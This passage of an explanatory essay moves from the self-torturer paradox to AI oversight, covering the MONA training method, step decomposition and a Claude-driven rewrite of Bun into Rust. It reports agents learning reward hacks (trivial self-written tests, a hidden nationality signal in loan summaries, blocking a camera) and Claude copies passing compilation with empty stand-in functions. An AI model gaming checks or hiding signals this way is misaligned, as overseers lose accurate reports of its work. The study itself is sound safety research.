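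They also explain how he could find no difference when he compares two neighbouring settings directly. Suppose that when he comes straight from 0, he reports "very great pain" 49% of the time at setting 750 and 51% of the time at 751. When he moves back and forth between the two, he reports it half the time at both, because what he feels depends partly on what he felt just before. He then can't detect by side-by-side comparison a difference that shows up when he starts from 0.

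The puzzle remains even if the self-torturer accepts that some steps hurt slightly more, as long as he thinks $10,000 is worth it every time. Voorhoeve and Binmore trace this to a common shortcut. When two options are nearly alike in one respect and clearly different in another, people ignore the first respect and decide by the second. If the chance of slight discomfort is 18% at setting 10 and 19% at setting 11, he treats the pain as equal and chooses the money. He does this a thousand times, but when he compares setting 1000 with setting 0, the difference in pain is large enough to outweigh the money. The psychologist Amos Tversky used choices built this way to lead experimental subjects into similarly circular preferences. When he pointed this out, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

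As a remedy, Voorhoeve and Binmore propose comparing distant settings. For each setting, the self-torturer asks how much money would make him indifferent between staying at 0 and moving there. He might want $60,000 to give up setting 11, with its $110,000 and mild discomfort, but be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749, with its $7.49 million and great pain. This gives each setting a single dollar value, so the ranking can't be circular. He can check the ranking by repeating the exercise from setting 1000.

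Simple arithmetic supports them if pain has a dollar value that adds up across steps. Someone who would give back $10 million to escape setting 1000 values escaping that pain at $10 million or more, an average of at least $10,000 per step. At least one step must therefore add $10,000 worth of pain or more, which is at least as much as the step pays him.

### Cigarettes and a sore back

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that every such case contains a step where the harm starts to outweigh the benefit. They imagine that each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing lung cancer. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, someone who smoked twenty a day for 27 years would have about an 86% chance of getting cancer, even though the last cigarette was no more dangerous than the first.

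If the pleasure is also the same each time, the standard theory permits only two policies, always smoking and never smoking. The total risk can't exceed the number of cigarettes times the risk of one, so if a single cigarette is worth its risk, a lifetime of them is too. Anyone who rejects a lifetime of smoking therefore has to refuse the first cigarette. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this far too strict, since it seems reasonable to smoke a few and then quit. But a defender of the standard theory can accept this conclusion and say that the occasional smoker is treating a tiny chance of death as zero.

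Their example of Barry is harder to answer. Barry has chronic back pain, exactly as bad as the pain at some setting on the dial. Researchers make him a one-time offer of $100,000 to take a single injection that will make his pain worse by an amount he can't notice. Taking the money seems reasonable however bad his back already is. But if the added pain starts to outweigh the money at a particular step, there must be some level of pain at which Barry should refuse.

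Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a good answer must let the self-torturer accept any single step on its own but still require him to stop somewhere in the series. Voorhoeve and Binmore's approach can't do this, because it gives a step the same value whether or not others follow it. Voorhoeve and Binmore would presumably say that Barry's choice looks obvious only because people use the same shortcut when they imagine it.

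### Reasons that belong to the series

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own answer starts with a writer working on a book. One Sunday at about four o'clock, the writer puts down the newspaper and goes back to work. Reading one more article wouldn't have kept the writer from finishing the book, and neither would any other single article on any other day. But a writer who always reads one more article will never finish.

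They call this a vague project, because no exact amount of work is just enough to complete it. Buying milk on the way home is different, because if there are seven shops on the route and you have passed six, you have to stop at the seventh. The writer never reaches a moment when they have to work. The project requires enough work over the whole period, and at any given moment it permits the writer to work even if reading would be more enjoyable and would do no harm.

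The self-torturer has two such projects: living relatively free of pain and making a reasonable amount of money. He may turn down a payment for the sake of the first, but he must accept some payments to achieve the second. He is rational if he stops at a setting that serves both. If he goes on to 1000, the whole series is irrational even though no single turn of the dial was. Barry faces only one choice, so he can't refuse on the grounds that he needs to stop a series.

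This also explains a variation in which the self-torturer has amnesia. Each week he has forgotten the earlier steps, believes that an accident caused his pain, and expects no further offers. He seems reasonable at every step and even at the end, whereas the original self-torturer doesn't, because he knows he is in a series.

This answer doesn't identify a best setting, and Tenenbaum and Raffman think there may not be one. People who take a break from an important memo to browse the web usually stop in time without calculating when, and the self-torturer is supposed to do the same. That may be enough for him, but it gives little help to anyone else who has to judge whether he has gone too far.

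Critics also question whether the projects are vague at all. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, since less pain is always better, and that it would be strange to aim for some vague level of "good enough" when writing a book. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's reasoning doesn't work for most vague projects or for the self-torturer. He compares such cases to the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. If the self-torturer is only another case of that puzzle, his example gives no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

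The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou addresses the apparent paradox that each move can be permissible although the series foreseeably leads to something unacceptable. She argues that the paradox comes from describing each act too narrowly. Turning the dial by one setting is trivial when described that way, but the man who does it may also be in the middle of wrecking his health, which he will do if nothing interrupts him. But this wider description fits only someone who is going to carry on, so an observer may not know whether it applies until late in the series.

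### Can small steps cross a radical gap?

In Tenenbaum and Raffman's version of the puzzle, no sum of money makes up for the highest settings. That is a radical difference in value, and it is natural to think that a series of small steps can't produce one. Whether this is right depends on what "radical" means, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities*, show with two definitions:

- **Stronger reading:** one item of the first type is better than any number of items of the second type.
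- **Weaker reading:** some number of items of the first type is better than any number of items of the second type.

Their later *Value Superiority* (2015) takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that a hundred years of ecstasy would be better for him than an eternity of muzak and potatoes. This commits him only to the weaker reading for single years, since he could still accept that one ecstatic year is worth less than a very long dull life.

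Several steps together can produce a radical gap in the stronger sense even though no single step has one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use three types of item worth 5, 3 and 2, where each extra item of the same type adds half as much value as the one before. The table extends their example.

| Type | One item | Two items | Three items | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
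| Second | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One item of the first type is worth 5, and no number of items of the third type can be worth that much. But three items of the second type are better than one of the first, and three of the third type are better than one of the second, so the sequence gets from the first type to the third in two ordinary steps.

The weaker reading gives a different result. Two items of the first type are worth 7.5, more than any number of the second, and two of the second type are worth 4.5, more than any number of the third. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that any finite sequence whose ends differ radically in the weaker sense must contain such a break. Suppose ten items of the first type are better than any number of the third. If some number of the second type is at least as good as those ten, that number is also better than any number of the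 third, so the break lies between the second and third types. If no number of the second type is as good as those ten, the break lies between the first and second. Repeating the argument proves the result for longer sequences.

The table also depends on extra items adding less and less value. Suppose instead that replacing part of a collection with something at least as good never makes the collection worse. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that if there is a gap in the stronger sense between the ends, there must also be one in that sense between some pair of neighbours. *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato 2026) shows that the same conclusion follows even if the gap between the ends is only in the weaker sense.

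These proofs assume a complete and transitive ranking, which the self-torturer doesn't have. They apply to him only once he has revised his preferences, and they don't identify which step contains the break. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagree about what to conclude. One option is to deny that small worsenings can ever lead to something radically worse, and the other is to accept that a slight step can still make a radical difference in the weaker sense.

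### Why a yes to each step isn't a yes to the whole

The self-torturer says a thousand times whether he would rather be at the next setting than the present one, but he never has to say whether he would rather be at 1000 than at 0. Each yes can be honest and well informed. But because his preferences aren't transitive, saying yes to every step doesn't imply that he prefers 1000 to 0.

An overseer who approves an AI system's steps one at a time can end up in the same position, even without the haste and fatigue that affect people who approve real agents' actions. Suppose an AI buys supplies for a company and can spend up to $1,000 without asking. Every week it requests a 1% increase, which will save the overseer a little time, and the overseer approves it. After five years and 260 increases, the limit is about $13,300, and the overseer has never considered whether the AI should have a limit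 that high.

Each answer to Quinn's puzzle suggests a different remedy. On Quinn's view, the overseer should set a ceiling of, say, $3,000 before the first request and keep to it, even though $3,030 would be just as safe. The ceiling will probably hold better if the overseer can't raise it alone, because the next 1% increase will look as reasonable as the earlier ones.

Under Voorhoeve and Binmore's method, the overseer would compare each proposed limit with the original $1,000 instead of last week's figure. A running total of the increases would serve much the same purpose. This works well if the company can estimate the danger, such as the largest loss from a single bad purchase.

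Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer requires giving the overseer more discretion. If no particular increase is the one that goes too far, the overseer must be free to refuse a request because the series has gone far enough, even if nothing is wrong with that request. A company takes that freedom away if it requires the overseer to give a specific objection to each refused request. Andreou's point about description implies that each request should state that it is one of a series of weekly increases and where the series will lead if it continues.

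The self-torturer with amnesia shows what can happen when the company divides the work among its employees. If a different employee handles each request, sees no record of earlier ones and expects no more, all 260 employees can act reasonably and the limit will still reach $13,300. A shared record would let them see the series, but they would also need a rule for when to stop, because the original self-torturer remembered every step, knew more were coming and still regretted the result.

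## Training an AI on approval of each step

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a kind of AI that he called an approval-directed agent. The agent predicts the rating its overseer would give each available action after thinking it over, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't search for actions that lead to a good outcome, so if a step is worth taking only because of what it makes possible later, the overseer has to recognise this and rate the step accordingly.

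In chess, for example, an agent trained to win looks for good moves, while an approval-directed agent looks for moves that its overseer thinks are good. It plays a brilliant move only if the overseer can recognize it as brilliant. But Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage with approval-directed agents. An overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a careless agent, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may have a reason to hide the error.

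Christiano later described the drawback on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can agree and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method with a similar aim, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), and tested it at Google DeepMind. The overseer's ratings shape the agent during training, whereas a coding agent asks its user for permission after its training is finished.

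### How early steps get credit for later rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more common. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an early action with the rewards that follow it, so a chess program can learn to sacrifice a piece for a win twenty moves later.

An agent can learn through the same mechanism to prepare something its designers wouldn't want. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step reward hacking when it requires at least two steps together. Armstrong's two asteroid coordinates also have to be combined, but the designers chose them, whereas the training process finds the steps of a multi-step reward hack.

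At step $i$, ordinary training and MONA favour the action $a_i$ that maximises these two quantities:

$$\text{Ordinary training:}\quad r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the current state, $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The sum is the expected reward from all later steps. MONA leaves it out and uses only the immediate reward $r^I$ and the approval $r^A$, the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. In practice, the trainers record a whole run, cut it into single steps, and train on each step as if it were a complete run.

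Rewarding every step doesn't have this effect by itself, because many developers who do so still train the agent to maximise the total reward. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told AXRP in 2025 that this is what people now usually mean by "process supervision". In their main comparisons, he and his co-authors gave both methods the same ratings, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

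The paper's formal analysis shows that a MONA agent has a reason to influence the immediate reward, the approval and the state its action produces, but no reason to influence later states or rewards. It can still gain by making a step look better than it is.

### An AI that writes its own tests

The first experiment represents a future in which people need an AI's help to check its work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for a solution, and then writes the code. A fixed copy of the model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but it isn't told to consider how much of the problem the tests cover. The code's score depends on how many of the model's own tests it passes, with a penalty for length.

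The model was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

The rating of the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the code. The invented numbers below illustrate why the two methods lead to different behaviour.

| Tests the agent writes | Weighted rating of the tests | Expected score for the code | Total |
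|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training compares the totals and so favours trivial tests, but MONA trains the first step by comparing only the ratings of the tests, which favours thorough ones.

The results followed this pattern. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was often repeating one trivial test and writing code that did little more than pass it. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent also tried easy tests during training, but it didn't settle on them, and its code kept improving.

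Daniel Filan pointed out on AXRP that a rater who judged only correctness would rate trivial tests as highly as thorough ones, so MONA would not discourage the trivial ones. Lindner answered that MONA would not encourage them either, and that the rater probably preferred varied tests without being told to. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the result may depend on an overseer with at least a slight preference for the better step. Lindner considers such a preference realistic, since a person would find ten identical tests strange even without knowing what they were for.

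MONA doesn't prevent the agent from cheating within a single step. For example, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised the test inputs instead of solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with the length penalty, because such code tends to be long.

### A hidden signal in a loan summary

In the second experiment, the same model summarizes a fictional loan application and then, seeing only the summary, accepts or rejects the application. A fixed copy of the model penalizes the summary for any reference to the applicant's nationality.

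Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A decision earns 1 point if it matches the data and loses 1 point if it doesn't. An agent can therefore average 1 point per decision by using nationality, but at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points if it ignores nationality.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in a blog post also called *MONA* that the ordinary agent's score was nearly perfect, even though the average penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the agent's score fell sharply. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. The MONA agent got about 70% of decisions right, and changing the nationality did not affect it. The researchers ran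 each method five times.

The penalty seems to have mattered less than you would expect from the design. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it, probably because the model already tended not to mention it before this training. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a hidden signal, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused the hiding.

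The researchers also tested whether the two steps were working together by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, the copy scored almost as well as the agent, because the agent was mostly exploiting how the model already reacted to tone. Later the agent did clearly better than the copy, so it had learned in its second step to interpret what it wrote in its first.

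### Two boxes and a camera

The third experiment uses a gridworld, usually four by four, with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the run when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point, each move subtracts 0.01, and a run lasts at most 50 moves. An agent that plans for the whole run uses a box to block the camera's view, then pushes both boxes in.

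Most moves earn no reward, so MONA needed a separate source of approval. For this, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how well a well-behaved expert could do from each position. The expert pushes in only one box and gains nothing from a blocked camera, so blocking the camera earns no extra approval. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

They then let the agent count actual rewards over longer stretches, from 1 move up to all 50. Beyond a certain length, it began to block the camera. With random errors in the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range, which Lindner put at roughly 5 to 15 moves, in which it did the task and left the camera alone. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. A designer of a real system wouldn't know how many steps a reward hack takes and would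 have to guess cautiously.

An agent trained with no approval also had to look further ahead to do the task, but it avoided the hack better than one trained with very inaccurate approval. This fits the design, in which the short horizon is meant to keep the agent safe and the approval is meant to make it competent.

Lindner told AXRP that he was surprised by how little the random errors mattered. Random errors are a mild test, though, because a real overseer may make the same mistake every time and keep rewarding the same harmful preparation. Lindner agreed that systematic errors could cause more trouble.

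### Large projects that the overseer understands

MONA sets no limit on how much a series of steps may change the world. Turner's 2020 formula could penalize almost every step of a project that produces reward only at the end. Under MONA, the overseer approves a preparatory step as soon as the agent takes it, provided the overseer understands what the step is for.

Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database. It copies the records, checks the copies and switches the staff over, and the overseer approves each step because they know how it leads to the next. The agent could also create a spare administrator account that would let it raise its own scores later. Ordinary training would reward the agent for creating the account because of those higher scores. Under MONA, later scores don't count towards the reward for a step, and the overseer has no reason to approve of creating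 the account.

MONA therefore doesn't train steps to cooperate towards an end that the overseer is unaware of. They may still do so by accident, when a step that the overseer approved for one purpose turns out to serve another. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example of why they can't prove more. An agent chooses between two paths with these rewards:

| Path | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
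|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts only the first step takes the upper path and gets the best total. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and ends up with −91. Counting only the first step can therefore lead to the same result as planning for all three, and if the 100 points came from a reward hack, the one-step agent would have found it by luck.

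Farquhar and colleagues think an agent is very unlikely to find a long and convincing reward hack this way. That is plausible for an elaborate deception, but less reassuring for a gradual build-up like the self-torturer's.

### An overseer who predicts the reward but not the harm

The approval has to be a forecast that doesn't use the action's real results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to an untrained copy of the model and based the approval on the copy's decision. The hidden signal came back, because a tone that swayed the copy's decision now earned approval directly.

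Inaction rollouts made impact penalties safer, but those designs used the forecast to penalize change. Here the forecast adds to the reward, so if the reward is flawed, forecasting it more accurately gives the agent more reason to exploit the flaw.

Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways an overseer could judge a step, starting with the safest.

| How the overseer judges the step | What could go wrong |
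|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | Good steps that the overseer couldn't build on earn nothing |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge it |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | The forecasters may expect a high score without saying that it comes from a hack |
| Continues from it in a realistic simulator and scores the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
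| Lets the agent continue in the simulator and scores the result | Any hack that works in the simulator can earn approval |
| Lets the agent continue in the real world and scores the result | The incentives are those of ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the best choice in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have carried out.

The researcher Richard Ngo raised an objection to even that method in 2020, and Filan put it to Lindner on AXRP. In the example, an AI is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the finished work. The book will turn out to be propaganda for AI, but the overseer approves the paragraph because they expect to enjoy the book or think it will sell well. The AI now has a reason to work towards the propaganda, even though its training counts only one step at a time.

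Filan concluded that the most dangerous overseer is one who foresees the high reward but not the harm. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't give extra approval for it, and one who foresees both will object. Lindner thought a person who imagines the path step by step was unlikely to foresee only the reward, but he accepted that a prediction market could fail this way. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal and simply bet on a high score.

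In Filan's other example, which seems harder to dismiss, the agent proposes handing part of the work to a computer program or a company. The overseer can tell that the program will pursue its stated target, but not how. This is Armstrong's subagent problem again, and it is just as hard here to say what counts as a subagent. Lindner called the choice of approval signal the key problem and said the team had no general answer.

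### How long a step should be

Within one step, a MONA agent has a reason to win approval by any means available. Lindner advises designers to choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For example, an agent on a research task might work for an hour before somebody judges its approach, instead of working for a day and being judged on the result.

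Longer steps give the AI more room for good strategies but also for tricks. Shorter steps are easier to judge, but the overseer has to judge more of them. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the safe step length for a system far more capable than people could be very short, but they don't know how short.

In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, a reader asked whether an agent trained on a vast number of small computer actions would just learn to please its judges. The reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer may approve a click on the wrong link but should then approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but still useful. The reply also suggested grouping perhaps 100 clicks into a step and showing the overseer the immediate result, which slightly relaxes the rule against using real results but leads to fewer simple mistakes.

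### What the agent can't learn

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 in the second game at first looked like a blunder to experts. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no human overseer could have predicted how useful it would be.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the AlphaGo example was less damaging than it sounds. Once AlphaGo had played the move, Lee and the commentators took it seriously. Other moves that programs have discovered look wrong until a player works through about ten further moves, which an overseer could do before giving a rating. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea. He expects MONA to reach well beyond human ability in some fields, because he finds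 it much easier to judge a research proposal than to think of one.

Two theorems in the paper show that if the approval for each action is the reward an expert could expect to earn afterwards, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, and if the expert is perfect, so is the agent. Both results assume perfect training and concern the measured reward, so they don't show that the agent does what people want when that reward is flawed.

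The experiments can't show how much MONA reduces performance in practice, because the researchers designed the tasks to contain reward hacks. Lindner told AXRP that they had begun with more realistic tasks, but agents at the time explored too poorly for multi-step training to work. Another experiment was a series of auctions between two agents. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude across auctions and MONA to prevent it, but neither method produced stable collusion, so the result was inconclusive.

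In January 2025, MONA's developers advised against using it for the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. The core team later moved on to other work and invited others to test the method on tasks chosen for reasons other than their potential for reward hacking.

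A reader of the blog post proposed an extension in which a weaker, trusted model makes the decisions and a stronger one learns only to give advice that the weaker one approves of. The reply was that this fails if developers also train the weaker model to succeed at the task, because it would learn to accept whatever advice works and stop restraining the stronger one.

### An agent that already has a plan

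MONA removes one reason for an agent to learn long-term plans, but the agent may have long-term aims from another source. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that thinks about its own goals and chooses a single action that commits its future selves to them. Training doesn't reward this, but the kind of agent that does well in training might also be the kind that thinks of doing it.

One gridworld experiment started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed the behaviour. This is encouraging, but the agent had only a learned habit. An agent that understood its training could try to prevent training from removing its plan, for example by making the steps it needs look good to the overseer. Lindner answered on AXRP that this argument starts with an agent already planning against people, and that MONA makes training less likely to produce one.

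If training does produce one, MONA offers little protection, because it never blocks an action. A low rating only makes similar actions less likely in future, but an agent needs to act only once to commit its future selves.

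## A million-move puzzle and a rewritten codebase

Checking an AI's work step by step is useful only if people can divide worthwhile projects into steps that somebody can check. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that they can, even when the AI is far more capable than its overseers. A large job becomes a set of bounded tasks, each with a limited result to deliver and limited time and resources.

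Drexler's simplest example is translation, a task that ends once the system has turned one text into another. A very good translation system may need to know a lot about history and chemistry, but gathering power wouldn't improve its translations, and trying to do so would make it less efficient. Engineering design is a larger example. One system turns the client's wishes into a specification, and others propose, simulate and score designs. Drexler also considers a standard worry, that an AI with the task of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. He answers that nobody has to give one system the whole task, because medical research already consists of many separate jobs, such as modelling biological systems, running experiments and allocating money.

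A bounded task can still have large effects. Designing a drug, for example, may change millions of lives. Drexler therefore wants strong human oversight when medical researchers commit money, experiment on living subjects or treat patients. He argues mainly from how people already organise research and software, but leaves open whether an AI could complete a very long chain of tasks without going wrong.

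### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

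In earlier tests, leading language models had solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks and then failed almost every time. A small error rate is enough to explain this. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong can expect its first mistake after about 100 moves, and its chance of making all 1,048,575 correctly is

$$0.99^{1{,}048{,}575} \approx 10^{-4577}$$

Meyerson and colleagues therefore have the model make only one move per call. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. The model returns its move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. No call includes the full history, so the model can't get lost in a long record of earlier moves.

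The model also answers each question several times, until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The next table applies this formula to a model with a 1% error rate.

| Required lead in votes | Chance that a wrong move wins | Chance that every move is right |
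|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | About $10^{-4577}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | About $3 \times 10^{-47}$ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

These figures assume that the errors are independent. But if a particular position confuses the model, the model may give the same wrong answer every time. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were often a sign of such confusion, so they discarded these answers instead of repairing them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

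The total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. For a puzzle with $s$ moves, the lead needed for a given overall reliability grows with $\ln s$, so the number of calls grows with $s \ln s$. Going from 10 disks to 20 multiplies the number of moves by about 1,000, but at a 1% error rate, the lead needed for a 90% chance of success only goes from 2 votes to 4.

Small subtasks make the voting affordable. Larger ones are much more expensive, because two votes agree only if their whole sequences of moves match. With $m$ moves per subtask, the expected cost contains the factor $1/p^{m-1}$. At a 1% error rate per move ($p = 0.99$), this factor is about 2.7 for subtasks of 100 moves and about 23,000 for subtasks of 1,000.

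For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. The system made every move correctly. It settled most moves within the first few votes, but one move took 18 rounds. In sample wrong answers for that move, the model read one peg's disks in the wrong order and took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2.

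### An answer key for every move

The puzzle comes with predefined steps and an answer key, while most large projects have neither. Meyerson and colleagues say they supplied the strategy so that they could test whether a model could carry out instructions, separately from whether it could work out what to do. They also acknowledge that a short computer program could solve the puzzle, but reply that they were studying how far a language model's reliability can extend.

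Before the voting, the researchers used the answer key to measure each model's error rate and choose a model and a lead. The voting doesn't use the key. Without one, designers might not know whether the right answer is the most common one, and voting makes errors more likely if it isn't. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong votes all agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right answer from 40% to about 23%. Voting also can't catch a mistake in the strategy, because every voter follows the same strategy.

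To begin answering where the steps come from, Meyerson and colleagues built a version that finds its own. Some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. With enough votes, this system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. This is a real advance, but multiplication, like the puzzle, splits neatly into parts and has answers that anyone can check. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems are hard to divide this way.

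They expect safety benefits too. An agent that sees only one small step needs little access to anything else, people can audit its work more easily, and separate agents have less opportunity to collude. This seems right for deliberate plans. But an agent that sees only one step also can't notice where the steps are leading, like the self-torturer with amnesia. If the million moves added up to something harmful, no voter would have the information to object.

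### 535,496 lines in eleven days

A project from May 2026 had no predefined steps and a much less complete set of correct answers to check against. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to release memory themselves, and the team kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, prevents many such mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows that ran up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product.

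Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, which produced a written guide. A workflow then determined how long each piece of data has to stay in memory and recorded the results in a table for the other copies of Claude to use. After a trial on three files, he started on the whole codebase, dividing the work differently at each stage.

| Stage | One part of the work | Automatic check |
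|---|---|---|
| Translation | One of 1,448 source files | None yet |
| Compiling | One of about 100 crates, the units that Rust compiles | The compiler, which at first reported about 16,000 errors |
| First runs | One of Bun's commands | Whether the command ran without crashing |
| Testing | One test file | Bun's existing test suite |

At each of these stages, one copy of Claude made the change, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

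Bun's test suite was the closest thing to an answer key. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version, and on Linux they make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code into the main project only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

He couldn't have read all 1,009,272 lines that the finished change added, because even at one line per second without sleep, that would have taken longer than the whole project. He read the guide and the memory table, watched the workflows' output, and compared much of the Zig and Rust code side by side. He also checked that the reviewing copies were catching real differences and that the tests were really running. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the workflow's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

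### What went wrong

Some of the early trouble came from routine commands that would have been harmless for a developer working alone. About two minutes into the main translation, one copy ran a command that sets aside unsaved changes, and another ran one that discards them. Because the copies were sharing the same files, they interfered with each other's work. Sumner banned the commands and gave groups of copies separate working folders.

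Dividing the code into crates also caused problems. The Zig version compiled as a single unit, and many of its parts had circular dependencies, which Rust doesn't allow between crates. Sumner had to run one workflow to decide where the interdependent code should go and another to move it. Finding the steps was a substantial part of this project.

At the compiling stage, some copies passed the check by replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, or by using other workarounds that they justified in long comments. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says the problem stopped within a few hours. The compiler alone could not expose the empty functions, though the tests would presumably have caught many of them later.

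By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Rust version placed a necessary action inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the feature worked for developers and failed for users. A reviewer comparing two nearly identical passages could easily miss this. The reviewers were also copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have been prone to some of the same mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce this kind of correlated error.

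Another fault arose between two stages. A copy of Claude had used a temporary number for the size of a storage block, with a note that a later stage would supply the real one. The later stage never did, and the temporary number lowered the limit on certain stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Each stage had passed its own checks, but no check made sure that the later stage completed what the earlier one had left unfinished.

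*Rust on My Bun*, a commentary on the project, mentions a user's complaint that the code failed even basic checks by Miri, a tool that looks for operations whose results Rust doesn't guarantee. Sumner writes that the team now runs Miri on a growing part of the code and has completed 11 rounds of security review since the merge. He also says the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version.

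The rewrite is good evidence that an AI can do a large software project in small, checked parts when it has a working original to copy and a thorough test suite. It is much weaker evidence about projects whose requirements people have to discover as they go.

### Correct, small and reversible

Voting, compilers and tests check whether a step is correct, meaning that it does what somebody specified. An impact measure estimates how much the step changes the world. It also matters whether anyone could reasonably undo the step. Correctness, low impact and reversibility don't guarantee one another.

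| Step | Correct | Small in impact | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
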